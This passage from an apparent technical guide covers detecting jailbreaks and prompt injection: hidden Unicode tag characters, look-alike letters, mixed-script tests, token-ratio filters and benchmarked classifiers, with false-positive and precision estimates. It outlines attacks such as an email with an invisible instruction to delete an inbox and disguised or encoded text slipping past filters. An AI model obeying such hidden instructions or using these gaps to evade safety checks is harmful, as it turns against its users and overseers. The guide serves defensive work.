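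The scanner first finds complete emoji and accepts the pencil and flag emoji, then tests the non-joiner against its neighbouring letters and the direction mark against its paragraph. None of these tests explains the last nine characters. The scanner can convert them to visible letters and pass the result to a check that judges meaning, which will find a mention of bread. The scanner is right to flag the note because it contains hidden text, but the note is not a jailbreak.

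### Counting compared with context

A much simpler approach is to count invisible characters. PromptShield scans prompts for hidden or misleading text, and its *Invisible Character Detection* describes one of its rules, which reports 16 or more invisible characters in a row as a medium-severity problem.

| Text | Longest invisible run | 16 in a row | Context rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family emoji with four people | 1 | Passes | Keep |
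| Persian message with 40 non-joiners | 1 | Passes | Keep |
| Flag of England | 6 | Passes | Keep |
| Nine stray tag characters | 9 | Passes | Flag |
| Hidden sentence of 60 tag characters | 60 | Flags | Flag |

The threshold works fairly well on ordinary text because languages and emoji nearly always place a visible character after every one or two invisible ones, and even a flag emoji has only six invisible characters in a row. Counting invisible characters across the whole message instead would be a serious mistake, because the Persian message contains 40, all used correctly.

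It misses short runs. A threshold of six would catch the stray tags in the teacher's note, but it would also catch the emoji for England's flag. No single threshold works reliably, because a damaged or suspicious run can be shorter than a legitimate one.

PromptShield's other rules partly make up for this. One high-severity rule reports tag characters that encode hidden text, and another reports an invisible character inside a visible word. The mere presence of an invisible character has low severity. When several of the rules for runs apply, the tool reports only the most specific one, which avoids repeated warnings about the same characters.

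PromptShield's rule about invisible characters inside words would cause the most trouble on a multilingual service. PromptShield describes such a character as a strong sign of an attempt to manipulate the prompt, and its documentation lists no exceptions for Persian or Indic scripts, flags, or joined emoji. The documentation also gives no error rates, so how often the rule flags ordinary text has to be estimated.

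Suppose 1% of a service's legitimate prompts are Persian messages that contain a non-joiner, and the rule flags all of them. Its false-positive rate would be at least 1%. If one jailbreak in ten contained an invisible character inside a word, the rule would catch 27 jailbreaks in 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag 997 Persian ones, for a precision of 2.6%. Those wrong flags would all fall on people writing in Persian, who can't avoid them without misspelling words.

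A scanner can combine the two approaches by first setting aside the characters that the context rules allow and then counting the rest. Even one or two remaining tag characters are unusual, but a few remaining zero-width characters probably come from copying, so each class needs its own threshold. The context rules take more work because they depend on Unicode data that changes every year, but they remove most of the false alarms that make a low threshold impractical.

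As with length, the thresholds should come from the service's own legitimate traffic, with each class of invisible character counted separately for each script. Counting the prompts that contain these characters separately from the characters themselves also helps, because one pasted document can contain more soft hyphens than a thousand short messages.

### What AWS recommends

AWS advises operators to remove tag characters before text reaches the model and provides sample code in Java and Python. It warns that a single cleaning pass can fail in Java, so its code repeats the pass until the text stops changing. Some systems store rare characters as pairs of units called surrogates, and the code also removes any surrogate left unpaired.

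This approach is easy to apply because the tag characters sit in one continuous range. AWS acknowledges that the model will then see some flags as plain black flags, and considers this acceptable for most business uses. Deleting zero-width characters would do more harm, because it would damage Persian and Sinhala text. An operator who wants to preserve the three flags can accept complete flag sequences first and strip only the remaining tags.

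The Java sample has a more serious effect on ordinary text. It looks for half-characters by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it would also delete complete characters whose last 16 bits match those of a half-character. These include a range of rare Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF, and the symbols of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages. Few users would notice, but the error is a good reason to test any cleaning code on a broad sample of the world's scripts before it goes live.

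AWS also suggests blocking the text with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, its service for filtering prompts and answers. The operator defines a "denied topic" with a written description and a few sample phrases. AWS offers two such definitions and recommends testing both on expected traffic for false positives. A denied topic can detect or block a prompt, but it cannot clean the prompt and pass it on to the model.

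The second definition needs correction before use. It is meant to cover tag characters in the two-part form that Java uses, but its five sample phrases all stand for code points between U+E0120 and U+E017F. Those are variation selectors, which Japanese and Chinese text can contain. An operator who copies the samples may therefore build a filter that targets the wrong characters and blocks some legitimate East Asian text. Testing each code point's number directly avoids this problem and is easier to verify.

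Removing tag characters doesn't make a prompt safe, since a visible jailbreak passes through unchanged. For this reason, AWS recommends keeping other defences against prompt injection. Another option is to make hidden characters visible. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, suggested that browsers show tag characters as gibberish instead of hiding them, and a chat service could do the same in its input box.

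### Who hid the text

You can't tell who inserted a run of invisible characters from the characters alone. If a user hid a request in a prompt to get it past a filter or a human moderator, the hidden text is the user's own jailbreak attempt, and it makes sense to treat the flag as evidence about the user.

AWS describes a different case, a prompt injection in which the user is the victim. A stranger emails the user a message that looks ordinary but contains an invisible instruction to delete the inbox. When the user asks an assistant to summarise their email, it may also delete the inbox.

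The scanner finds the same characters in both cases, so the operator has to record where the text came from. Emails, uploaded files and web pages that the assistant fetched are outside sources. Hidden text in them is a reason to keep that text from the model and warn the user about the document, but it should not count against the user's account.

Hidden characters in the chat box are harder to interpret because people paste text into it. Goodside's demonstration in January 2024 used pasted text, and someone who copies a recipe or a prompt from a forum can't see any hidden characters that came with it. A service that records paste events can tell that the text arrived all at once, but the user may still have prepared it elsewhere. Without other evidence, such as repeated attempts with different hidden requests, it is safer to assume that the user doesn't know about the characters. Showing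 them to the user doesn't harm an honest person and may explain a strange answer.

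## Finding look-alike characters without penalising multilingual text

Look-alike characters are already visible, so showing a prompt back to its writer doesn't help detect them, though it does expose hidden characters. A Cyrillic а and a Latin a can look identical on screen but have different code points, so a keyword list misses any word with even one substituted letter. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections for language research, notes that such characters can disrupt tools for detecting hate speech.

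A reader recognises a word spelled with look-alike characters by its shape. A language model receives different tokens from those of the normal spelling, but it can often infer the word from the rest of the sentence, as it can with a typo. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models can often, but not always, identify the original character. A model can therefore understand a disguised word that a filter misses. The defender has to detect the substitution without treating everyone who writes in Russian or Greek as an attacker.

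### Comparing skeletons

The Unicode Consortium's security standard includes a table that sorts look-alike characters into groups and gives each group a plain representative called a prototype. The table covers about 6,565 characters, according to the developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program uses it to compute a string's skeleton in four steps:

1. Split each accented letter into a base letter and a separate accent.
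2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Split accented letters again, in case step 3 introduced new ones.

If the text contains Arabic or Hebrew, the program first arranges the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The word "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its second letter is Latin or Cyrillic.

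A program can protect a keyword list by computing the skeleton of every listed word in advance and comparing it with the skeleton of each word in the prompt. The listed words need converting too because the conversion changes some ordinary characters. The digit 1 becomes the letter l, and m becomes r followed by n, since "rn" looks like m in many fonts. "Modem" and "modern" therefore have the same skeleton, although neither contains an unusual character. So a check should count a match only if the word in the prompt also contains a letter from an unexpected script or a special form of a letter.

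The groups are also rather broad. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three share a prototype, even if nobody would confuse the first with the third. The Unicode Consortium accepts this because measuring degrees of similarity would be much slower. It warns that programs should use skeletons only for comparison, not as a cleaned-up version of the text. The table can change between versions of Unicode, so an operator has to recompute stored skeletons after each update.

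### Testing for mixed scripts

A script is a writing system such as Latin, Greek or Cyrillic. The mixed-script test looks up which scripts each character can belong to, then checks whether all the characters in a string share at least one script. A word that contains a Latin r and a Cyrillic с is mixed because those two letters have no script in common. Digits and most punctuation count as part of every script, so "room12" is not mixed.

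Japanese normally mixes three scripts in one sentence. The standard therefore adds a combined Japanese category to the characters of all three, and does something similar for Korean and Chinese.

The test works without a list of forbidden words, but it does not flag a word whose letters all come from the same foreign script.

### Normalizing compatible forms

Unicode defines four standard forms of normalization. The most relevant here is NFKC, which replaces variants of a character with the plain version. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) lists the variants, which include different fonts and widths, circled numbers, superscripts and fractions. NFKC turns the full-width word "Ｃｉｒｃｌｅ", whose letters are as wide as Chinese characters, into "Circle". It does the same to "𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾", whose letters are meant for mathematical formulas.

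NFKC leaves a Cyrillic а or a Greek ο unchanged because Unicode treats them as separate letters, not variants of Latin ones. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, therefore uses a separate table of look-alikes.

Normalization can also change what a text means. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, which would ruin a maths question. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. It is safer to run the check on a normalized copy and send the original to the model.

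### One word through all three methods

The Unicode Consortium illustrates its mixed-script test with several versions of the word "Circle". The next table adds the results of the other two methods.

| Version of "Circle" | Same skeleton as plain "Circle"? | Mixed-script test | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Latin letters | Yes | Passes | Unchanged |
| Three Latin and three Cyrillic letters | Yes | Flags | Unchanged |
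| Six Cyrillic letters | Yes | Passes | Unchanged |
| Digit 1 instead of l | Yes | Passes | Unchanged |
| Latin C and five mathematical letters | Yes | Passes | Plain "Circle" |
| Six mathematical letters | Yes | Passes | Plain "Circle" |

Skeletons match all five altered versions, but only if the program already has "Circle" on its list. The mixed-script test needs no list but catches only one of the five. The mathematical letters pass this test because Unicode assigns them to no particular script.

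The order of the steps matters when a program combines these methods. As paultendo found, the look-alike table and NFKC disagree on 31 characters. One is the long s in old books (ſ), which looks like f but which NFKC turns into s. Normalization can also create a false alarm. Many keyboards type the "µ" in "µm" (micrometre) as a micro sign that belongs to no particular script. NFKC turns this sign into the Greek letter mu, and the word then mixes Greek and Latin. The mixed-script test should therefore run on the original text.

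### Who mixes scripts for good reasons

People usually mix scripts for ordinary reasons. The next table shows the results of the basic mixed-script test on whole messages and on single words, where a word ends at a space, hyphen or other punctuation mark.

| Legitimate text | Example | Whole message | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual sentence | The Russian word for bread is хлеб. | Flags | Passes |
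| Symbol in science | The time step is Δt. | Flags | Flags |
| Phonetic notation | "Think" is pronounced /θɪŋk/. | Flags | Flags |
| Brand name with a separate letter | Toys-Я-Us | Flags | Passes |
| Brand name with a letter inside a word | HλLF-LIFE | Flags | Flags |
| Japanese word for T-shirt | Tシャツ | Flags | Flags |
| Decorative lettering | A profile name in mathematical letters | Passes | Passes |

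Social media users often paste mathematical letters to imitate bold or handwritten type. This decorative lettering passes the script test, but a rule that flags every prompt changed by NFKC would catch it, along with every fraction or superscript character.

Pasted code is a less obvious source of false alarms. Many programming languages write a line break inside text as a backslash followed by the letter n. If a Russian greeting comes next, a simple program treats the Latin n as part of the Cyrillic word and reports mixed scripts. A check that recognises code can remove such sequences first.

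Combining the script test with skeletons removes most of the remaining false alarms. The rule would then flag a mixed word only if its skeleton matched that of a dictionary word or a listed keyword. The half-Cyrillic "Circle" would still trigger the rule, but "Δt", "HλLF" and the Japanese T-shirt would not, because replacing their foreign letters with look-alikes doesn't produce an English word. However, the rule would miss disguised names and misspellings that are not in the dictionary.

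### Words rather than messages

Checking for mixed scripts within each word, instead of across the whole message, avoids flagging everyone who quotes a word from another script. Most bilingual writing mixes scripts within a word much less often than within a message, because people normally finish a word in the script they started it in.

Suppose 2% of a service's legitimate prompts contain two scripts, and 3% of those contain a mixed word. Suppose also that 10% of jailbreaks contain a mixed word, and that jailbreaks make up 0.27% of prompts, as before.

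| Rule | Jailbreaks flagged per 100,000 prompts | Legitimate prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scripts in the message | 27 | 1,995 | 1.3% |
| Two scripts in one word | 27 | 60 | 31% |

Both rules catch the same jailbreaks, but the per-message rule produces 33 times as many false alarms. Nearly all of these would affect translators, language learners and people whose language doesn't use the Latin alphabet. Those users often mix scripts because product names and technical terms tend to stay in Latin letters.

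The per-word rule misses a word written entirely in foreign look-alikes, such as the all-Cyrillic "Circle". Comparing skeletons catches it but can also flag ordinary Russian. For example, the Russian word "сор" ("litter") has the same skeleton as "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that a search for such pairs is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. The surrounding words help tell a disguised word from a real one, since "сор" would be odd in the middle of an English sentence but not in a Russian one.

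### What browsers learned from domain names

Web browsers have dealt with the same problem for years. Domain names can contain letters from most scripts, so a fraudster may register a name that looks like a bank's. When a browser flags a name as suspicious, it displays the name in Punycode, a coded form that begins with "xn--" and uses only plain Latin letters, digits and hyphens. The link still works, but the displayed name no longer looks like the bank's.

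Firefox originally showed foreign letters only under a list of top-level domains (endings such as .com) whose registries had applied to Mozilla and had adequate rules against imitation. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, this changed in 2012 because legitimate names under many other endings did not display properly, and many new endings were about to appear, which would have made the list hard to maintain. Mozilla kept the list but added a rule based on scripts. The rule applies separately to each label (the part of a name between dots), so a Russian name can end in .com.

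Chrome's developers measured false alarms before adopting a similar rule. In *Implement a new IDN display policy*, the Google engineer jungshik reported that the new policy would show about 0.2% of roughly a million internationalized .com names in Punycode, along with 48 of 200,000 names in .xyz and 3 of 25,000 in .jp. Some of these names may have been real imitations, so the false-alarm rates could be lower. Of the affected .com names, 94% contained characters outside the recommended set, which suggests that the choice of allowed characters mattered far more than the rule on mixing scripts.

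The same policy left out a check for names written entirely in look-alikes, because it would have blocked ordinary names such as the German "bücher" (books) and the Russian domain ending "рф". In 2017, the researcher Xudong Zheng demonstrated the weakness this left by registering a name that looked almost identical to apple.com but consisted of Cyrillic letters. CIO reported that Google responded by adding a check in Chrome 58.

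The new check is much narrower than the one Google had rejected. *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the current rules. The browser shows an all-Cyrillic label made of Latin look-alikes in Punycode only if the domain ending is neither Cyrillic nor, like .ru, known for hosting many Cyrillic names. The ending provides context that distinguishes a Russian website from an imitation, just as the surrounding sentence can for "сор".

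Mozilla, by contrast, argued that such imitations had not been a significant problem and that only registries could police them properly. It also wanted to avoid treating other scripts as second-class. The argument about registries does not apply to chatbots, because no registry reviews a prompt before someone sends it.

Chrome later restricted mixing further. Latin letters can now share a label only with Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones, so a name like the Japanese word for T-shirt, which mixes the two, is still allowed. According to Chromium, the major registries already prohibited other mixtures, so the stricter rule would affect hardly any legitimate names. Engineers discussing the change at Mozilla asked how many names it would affect and whether any belonged to popular sites. Before adding another look-alike rule, a Chromium developer checked about a million .com names registered as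 of March 2017 and found that the rule affected none of them.

Chrome also matches its response to the strength of the evidence. For a suspicious mixture, it only changes how it displays the name. It shows a full-page warning only if the name's skeleton matches that of a site the user has recently visited often or one of the 500 most popular domains. The user can dismiss the warning, and Chrome doesn't show it for sites the user already visits regularly.

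The low false-alarm rates for domain names probably don't apply to prompts. A domain label is short and contains no formulas, phonetic symbols or code, and registries have already removed many odd character mixtures. Operators can still use the same method, counting how many legitimate prompts in each language a proposed rule would flag before they turn it on.

### Counting characters per token

All these methods depend on tables of known characters. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that needs no such table. The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low.

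The filter relies on how tokenizers are trained. Many start with single bytes and repeatedly join the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Common words eventually become single tokens, while unfamiliar strings are split into short pieces. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version of the same length takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

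Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven open datasets and disguised each one with five simple encodings, such as reversed text. They chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, all encodings | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
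| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The paper reports accuracy rather than separate detection and false-positive rates, but its other results make it possible to estimate both. Each tokenizer has the same accuracy on four of the five encodings, which is 99.6% for GPT-4o's. The simplest explanation is that the filter caught nearly every encoded prompt and that all the errors were the same wrongly flagged ordinary prompts. Since each comparison used equal numbers of encoded and ordinary prompts, an overall error of 0.4% would then mean a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. Reversed text was slightly harder to detect, with an implied detection rate of about 99.6% for GPT-4o's tokenizer.

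The high accuracy is partly due to the test data, in which encoded prompts outnumber ordinary ones five to one. If one jailbreak in ten were encoded, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.8% would catch 27 jailbreaks in 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 798 legitimate ones, for a precision of 3.3%. The real false-positive rate could be higher or lower, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure accuracy, and about 60% of the ordinary prompts came from two specialised collections, one on the video game Dota 2 and one on a museum display about science. Users who paste passwords, file hashes or dense code would presumably trigger the filter more often.

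The filter can recognise encoded text as short as about three tokens, so it can check a long prompt in small overlapping windows and find an encoded passage inside ordinary prose. However, each window adds another chance of a false alarm. A 300-token prompt has 296 windows of five tokens. If the filter wrongly flagged one ordinary window in a thousand, it could flag up to 30% of legitimate prompts of that length.

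Other languages are a bigger problem. The filter confuses ordinary Chinese and Arabic with encoded English because they also have few characters per token. To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan run a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, which splits many characters in these scripts into fragments. They decode each token separately and add up the lengths. The total equals the length of the prompt for ordinary Latin text but is greater for Chinese or Arabic. The filter can then skip text in other scripts, but this means it doesn't check that text for encoding. They did not test this method on languages such as Russian or Hindi.

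They did not test look-alike letters either. A word with substituted letters probably splits into more tokens, but one such word hardly affects the average. If a prompt has 450 characters and 100 tokens, and a substitution splits one word into five tokens instead of one, the ratio falls from 4.5 to 4.3, still far above every threshold. The filter is therefore better suited to finding wholly encoded passages than individual altered words, which skeletons and script tests detect better. Running the filter adds very little computation, because the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

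### Whether normalizing first helps a classifier

A classifier that judges meaning may also misread altered letters, so an operator might normalize the text before classifying it. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Baszta*, using a safety classifier they built for Polish. Look-alike letters changed 5.5% of its decisions, and replacing them with plain letters reduced this to zero. When the team combined six kinds of alteration, 8.7% of decisions changed without normalization and 3.0% with it. These are best-case results, because the team was reversing its own alterations.

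The choice of look-alike table can greatly affect detection. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) tested email fraud detectors on altered messages. A model that relied on hand-built features caught 93.12% of the fraudulent messages with a full table and only 50.72% with none. A simpler model based on word frequencies caught about 99% either way.

But a larger table isn't always better. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of AI-written text, which are not jailbreak classifiers but face the same problem with altered letters. They compared a hand-picked table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list. The small table reversed 61.8% of the substitutions and, together with other cleaning steps, restored detection to 86–104% of its normal level. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters but failed to restore detection. It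 also made four of the nine detectors misclassify more unaltered human text as AI-written, while the small table did not. A likely reason is that the full list also changes ordinary characters, for example by turning every m into "rn". The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons this way.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* adds that normalizing text during classification was an effective defence, but normalizing the training data as well removed the examples of altered text from which the detector could learn. Its normalization would also harm a multilingual service. It deletes all invisible format characters, including those needed to spell some Persian words correctly, and strips the accents that distinguish many Vietnamese words.

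An operator can avoid much of this damage by replacing letters only in words that fail the mixed-script test. Russian sentences and Vietnamese accents would then reach the classifier unchanged, while the half-Cyrillic "Circle" would be converted entirely to Latin letters.

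## Structural rules compared with semantic classifiers

A semantic classifier judges a prompt by its meaning. Ideally, it would pass a novelist's long style guide and flag only prompts meant to defeat the model's safety training. How close a real classifier comes to this depends on how it represents the text and on its training examples.

### How semantic classifiers work

The type of semantic classifier that needs the least computation puts a simple classifier on top of an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Developers train only the classifier, not the embedding model. The classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of numbers are typical of jailbreaks. A common choice is a random forest, which uses the majority prediction of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the 40th number is above 0.2.

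A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model trained on general text. Developers then train the model itself on labelled prompts, so it can learn which parts of a prompt matter.

A large model can also act as a judge without special training. The operator writes instructions that define a jailbreak, and the model returns a verdict, often with a confidence score and an explanation. The operator can change the definition by editing the instructions, but every check requires a call to a large model.

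### NVIDIA's embedding classifier

NVIDIA's model card for *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* describes an embedding-based classifier. The classifier represents each prompt as 768 numbers and passes them to a random forest. NVIDIA trained it on about 8,200 prompts from three open datasets, plus jailbreaks made with garak, a tool for testing models' security.

NVIDIA evaluated the classifier on JailbreakHub, the collection Shen and colleagues released. It missed 4.35% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.42% of the other prompts. At a base rate of 0.27%, it would flag 258 jailbreaks and 419 legitimate prompts in every 100,000, for a precision of about 38%. In JailbreakHub, where about 9% of prompts are jailbreaks, the same error rates give a precision of about 96%.

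These figures suggest that jailbreaks and ordinary game prompts are easier to separate than they looked in Shen and colleagues' plot. However, NVIDIA doesn't say in the model card whether it removed training prompts that also appear in JailbreakHub. Some overlap is likely because users copy jailbreaks so widely, and overlap would make the error rates look better than they are.

NVIDIA's length rule detected 31% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 7.44%, but that result isn't directly comparable with the classifier's because the two tests used different prompts. The length rule's test included plain harmful requests, which are too short for that rule to detect. The classifier is probably much better, but these figures don't reliably measure the difference.

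### Fine-tuned detectors

Piet and colleagues compared detectors on one dataset and set each threshold to allow 1% false positives. They fine-tuned their own detector from a Llama model with three billion parameters. Prompt Guard is a much smaller, ready-made classifier from Meta.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Precision at a base rate of 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 13.1% | 19% |
| Llama detector, trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 21% |
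| Llama detector, retrained every week | 0.2% | 21% |

Precision hardly changes because all three have the same false-positive rate. When Piet and colleagues lowered that rate to 0.1%, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Their precisions were then 72% and 73%, respectively.

Prompt Guard was at a disadvantage in this test. The other detectors were trained on the first month of the same dataset, where most jailbreaks come from 76 setups. Prompt Guard can process only 512 tokens at once, and the average jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection is longer than that. Piet and colleagues split longer prompts into segments and kept the highest score, which gives a long legitimate prompt several chances to cause a false alarm.

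### Large models as judges

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a check in the company's Guardrails software that uses a large model as a judge. The model receives up to ten recent turns of the conversation and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. OpenAI suggests a starting threshold of 0.7.

The company tested four of its models as judges on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks. The fourth column below shows the company's precision figures converted to the base rate used so far.

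| Judge | AUC | Precision in the test, at a 90% detection rate | Precision at a base rate of 0.27% | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.3% | 28% | 99.7% | 7.4 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 0% | 7.1 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 99.9% | 73% | 100% | 3.0 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 96.8% | 7.6% | 0% | 1.5 seconds |

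In the test, 96.8% of the default judge's flags were correct, so it was about 30 times as likely to flag a jailbreak as a legitimate conversation. With 369 legitimate prompts for every jailbreak, it would make about 30 correct flags for every 369 wrong ones, so 7.6% of its flags would be correct. The same calculation gives 73% for GPT-4.1, but that figure is very uncertain because rounding alone allows anything from 64% to 84%.

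The two zeros probably result from coarse confidence scores. If a judge gives its highest score to more than 1% of legitimate conversations, any threshold that flags something will exceed the 1% limit on false positives. The default judge also can't be made much more sensitive, because at a detection rate of 95% its precision in the test fell to 50%, the same as if it had flagged every conversation.

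GPT-4.1 generated the test's legitimate conversations by expanding harmless single prompts into five-turn dialogues. It was also the most accurate judge, possibly because it detected its own style. Real users who write long games or system prompts could cause many more false alarms.

OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak also makes the distinction between form and meaning less clear. The judge is meant to flag attempts to override rules, disguise a request or make the model play an unfiltered character. OpenAI leaves a plain request for bomb-making instructions to a separate moderation check. The judge therefore looks mainly for a setup, as a structural heuristic does, but it can interpret what the instructions mean, while a phrase search only matches their words.

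### Different checks on the same attacks

NVIDIA and OpenAI each tested their own product on data they chose, and Piet and colleagues built the detectors that beat Prompt Guard. These results can't be used to rank classifiers against structural rules, because the tests used different prompts, thresholds and definitions of a jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, though they tested only one measure of form, perplexity. They ran the same kinds of attack against a perplexity filter and several classifiers, including WildGuard (a fine-tuned language model) and GuardReasoner (which generates a chain of reasoning before its verdict). The table gives the share of attacks that each check detected before the prompt reached Llama 3.

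| Attack | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks from JailbreakHub | 0% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| GCG strings | 38% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Readable jailbreaks from AutoDAN | 0% | 58% | 98% | 99% |
| Harmful prompts in Bengali | 0% | 0% | 20% | 65% |
| Multi-turn attacks from one public dataset | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 26% |

The classifiers did far better on English jailbreaks in a single prompt. Prompt Guard had a perfect score on handwritten jailbreaks, while Piet and colleagues measured 13.1%. These results are compatible because Piet and colleagues chose a threshold to limit false positives and used a different sample. Even the best classifier in the table missed about three quarters of attacks spread over several turns.

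Better detection came with more false alarms. Wang and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They report most of these results on a relative scale, which implies false-positive rates of at least about 2% for Prompt Guard, 10% for GuardReasoner and 12% for WildGuard. The perplexity filter had the lowest rate of all the checks. GuardReasoner also needed the most memory and caused one of the longest delays, while Prompt Guard's delay was negligible.

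### What classifiers learn from templates

Prompt Guard caught all the handwritten jailbreaks but none of the harmful requests in Bengali. This could be because the classifier had learned to recognise English setups, or because it processes Bengali poorly.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence. Hawkins and colleagues trained several detectors, mostly on Shen and colleagues' collection, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

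| Method | AUC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned | 0.997 | 1.7% |
| Word frequencies with an ensemble of decision trees | 0.986 | 4.2% |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.954 | 15.1% |
| Unchanged BERT embeddings with logistic regression | 0.912 | 18.9% |

Fine-tuning worked best, but one detector came close using only word frequencies, ignoring word order. Most jailbreaks in this collection are evidently recognizable by vocabulary alone. The fine-tuned model was 98.4% accurate overall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.6% and, at a base rate of 0.27%, a precision of about 14%.

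Hawkins and colleagues also extracted keywords from both groups of prompts. "ChatGPT" appeared in both, but jailbreaks were more likely to mention OpenAI and ethics. They suggest that discussing the model's own developer and rules may be a sign of a jailbreak. This sign is similar to the exemption feature in the structural checklist. A classifier that relies too heavily on it may flag a student who asks about OpenAI's policies and miss a jailbreak written for another company's model.

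Learning wording doesn't prevent a classifier from recognising new strategies. Hawkins and colleagues held out one strategy at a time, trained on the rest, and measured how many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks the detector missed:

| Strategy left out of training | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 0% |
| Claiming privileged access | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 4% |
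| Appealing to ethics | 8% |

The detector missed the most jailbreaks when the unseen strategy was least like the others. Classifiers assigned most of the strategy labels, and the paper gives their accuracy only as above 80%, so some examples of the "unseen" strategy could have remained in the training data. Performance on new strategies may therefore be worse than reported.

A classifier can also learn how legitimate users behave in a particular setting. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* uses BERT-based models to score messages from medical students on professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. Six people rated 2,302 messages on these features to provide training and test data.

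On 281 messages from conversations kept out of training, the best classifier caught 50 of 61 jailbreak attempts (a detection rate of 82.0%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 legitimate messages (a false-positive rate of 7.7%), giving a precision of 74.6%. Precision was high because more than a fifth of the messages were jailbreak attempts, under a definition that includes inappropriate and off-task behaviour. If only 0.27% of messages were jailbreak attempts, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of less than 3%.

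### Alarming words in innocent questions

A classifier may also rely on the vocabulary of the payload. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call harmless prompts with alarming words "pseudo-malicious" in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Their examples include a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake and one from a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for.

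Each detector's threshold was set to allow about 5% false positives on ordinary instructions. The detectors were then tested on OR-Bench prompts that look malicious but are harmless. Each detector was also retrained with such prompts labelled as harmless.

| Detector | False positives on ordinary prompts | On pseudo-malicious prompts | On pseudo-malicious prompts after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
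| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 26% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 27% |
| GradCuff | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 1% |

SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge the request, did worst by far. Most of the others measure signals inside the protected model or how its answers change when the prompt changes slightly, so they are not typical of the classifiers described above. Zhang and colleagues conclude that false positives rise sharply for most detectors. The rate at least doubled for four of the seven and fell slightly for two.

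Retraining reduced every detector's false positives on these prompts, but six detectors also caught fewer attacks. SaP's detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%. SelfDefend still detected 99% of the attacks, all of which were GCG strings, but it also still flagged a quarter of the innocent questions that sounded alarming.

If 2% of a service's legitimate prompts were pseudo-malicious, SelfDefend's overall false-positive rate would rise only from 4% to 5%, but those prompts would account for 22% of the false alarms. People who ask about medicine, crime or security would be the most affected.

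A roleplay or length rule would pass the question about the cake because it is short and has no setup. It would be more likely to flag Ilse's flooded city, even though that contains nothing alarming. Structural rules and semantic classifiers tend to make mistakes on different prompts, so a low false-positive rate for one is weak evidence that the other would rarely flag the same users by mistake.

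### The shape of a conversation

Some attacks develop over several turns, and a content classifier may find nothing harmful until the end. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) examined whether the shape of a conversation could give an earlier warning. One language model attacked four target models in 7,525 conversations of up to eight turns, and a second model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The attacker and judge were also among the four targets. About 70% of the attacks succeeded.

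The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers, so a conversation became a path through space. They measured features such as the length of the path, the distance between its ends and how long it kept moving in one direction. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the attack would succeed.

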